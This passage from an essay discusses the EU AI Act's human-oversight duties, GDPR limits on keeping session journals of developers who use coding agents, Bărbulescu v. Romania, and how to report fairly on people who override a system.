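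Defenders of the AI Act can reply that its duties fall on companies, not on the individual overseer. The requirement to give that person training, authority and support is meant to prevent a company from appointing someone powerless. This partly answers Elish's concern, because an overseer's lack of authority would be evidence against the deployer. But the Act doesn't stop an employer from disciplining the person recorded as giving the approval.

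Naming a responsible person still helps avoid confusion about who should act. Before blaming a supervisor, it is reasonable to ask whether they could have known what the command would do and had a practical way to prevent it. The developer in the build example could not have known and had no practical way to prevent the write, unless they had ignored an available sandbox that would have blocked it.

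### The supervisor as the subject of the record

A session journal also records the people who use the agent, including the instructions they typed and the hours they worked. Kainan and Hershman's format identifies the owner and any reviewers by login or email address.

In the EU, information about an identifiable employee is personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). An employer needs a lawful reason to collect it, has to tell employees what it collects, and should keep no more than it needs. Consent is usually a poor basis because an employee may not feel free to refuse. For a high-risk system, the AI Act's logging duty will give the employer a reason to keep some records. That duty doesn't apply to an ordinary coding agent, so the employer needs another reason to keep session records, such as investigating security incidents, and has to weigh it against employees'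 privacy.

Advance notice of monitoring is particularly important. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), an employer had read a man's messages and then dismissed him. The European Court of Human Rights found that Romania had not adequately protected his privacy, partly because its courts had failed to establish whether the employer had told him beforehand about the nature and extent of the monitoring. Some countries go further, such as Germany, where a works council has a say before the employer introduces technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance.

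The AI Act also requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. This duty could apply to the software that reads the journals, even if it doesn't apply to the coding agent, because Annex III covers systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. If a manager has a model read the team's transcripts and rank the developers, that model would probably need its own logs and human oversight from December 2027. A model that only looks for dangerous commands has a different purpose but could use the same transcripts, so the employer should write down the purpose and keep to it.

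The law firm DLA Piper recommends that companies record and analyse cases in which people override a system, because a pattern of disagreement may reveal a fault in it. The same data could make someone who often refuses commands look slow or difficult, which would encourage them to approve more. A company can avoid most of this problem by reporting only on groups, as Hou and colleagues recommend, and opening an individual's sessions only to investigate a particular incident. Employees should also be able to see their own records, which the GDPR generally entitles them to request. After an incident, those records may be a developer's best evidence that the approval prompt showed only `cargo build`.
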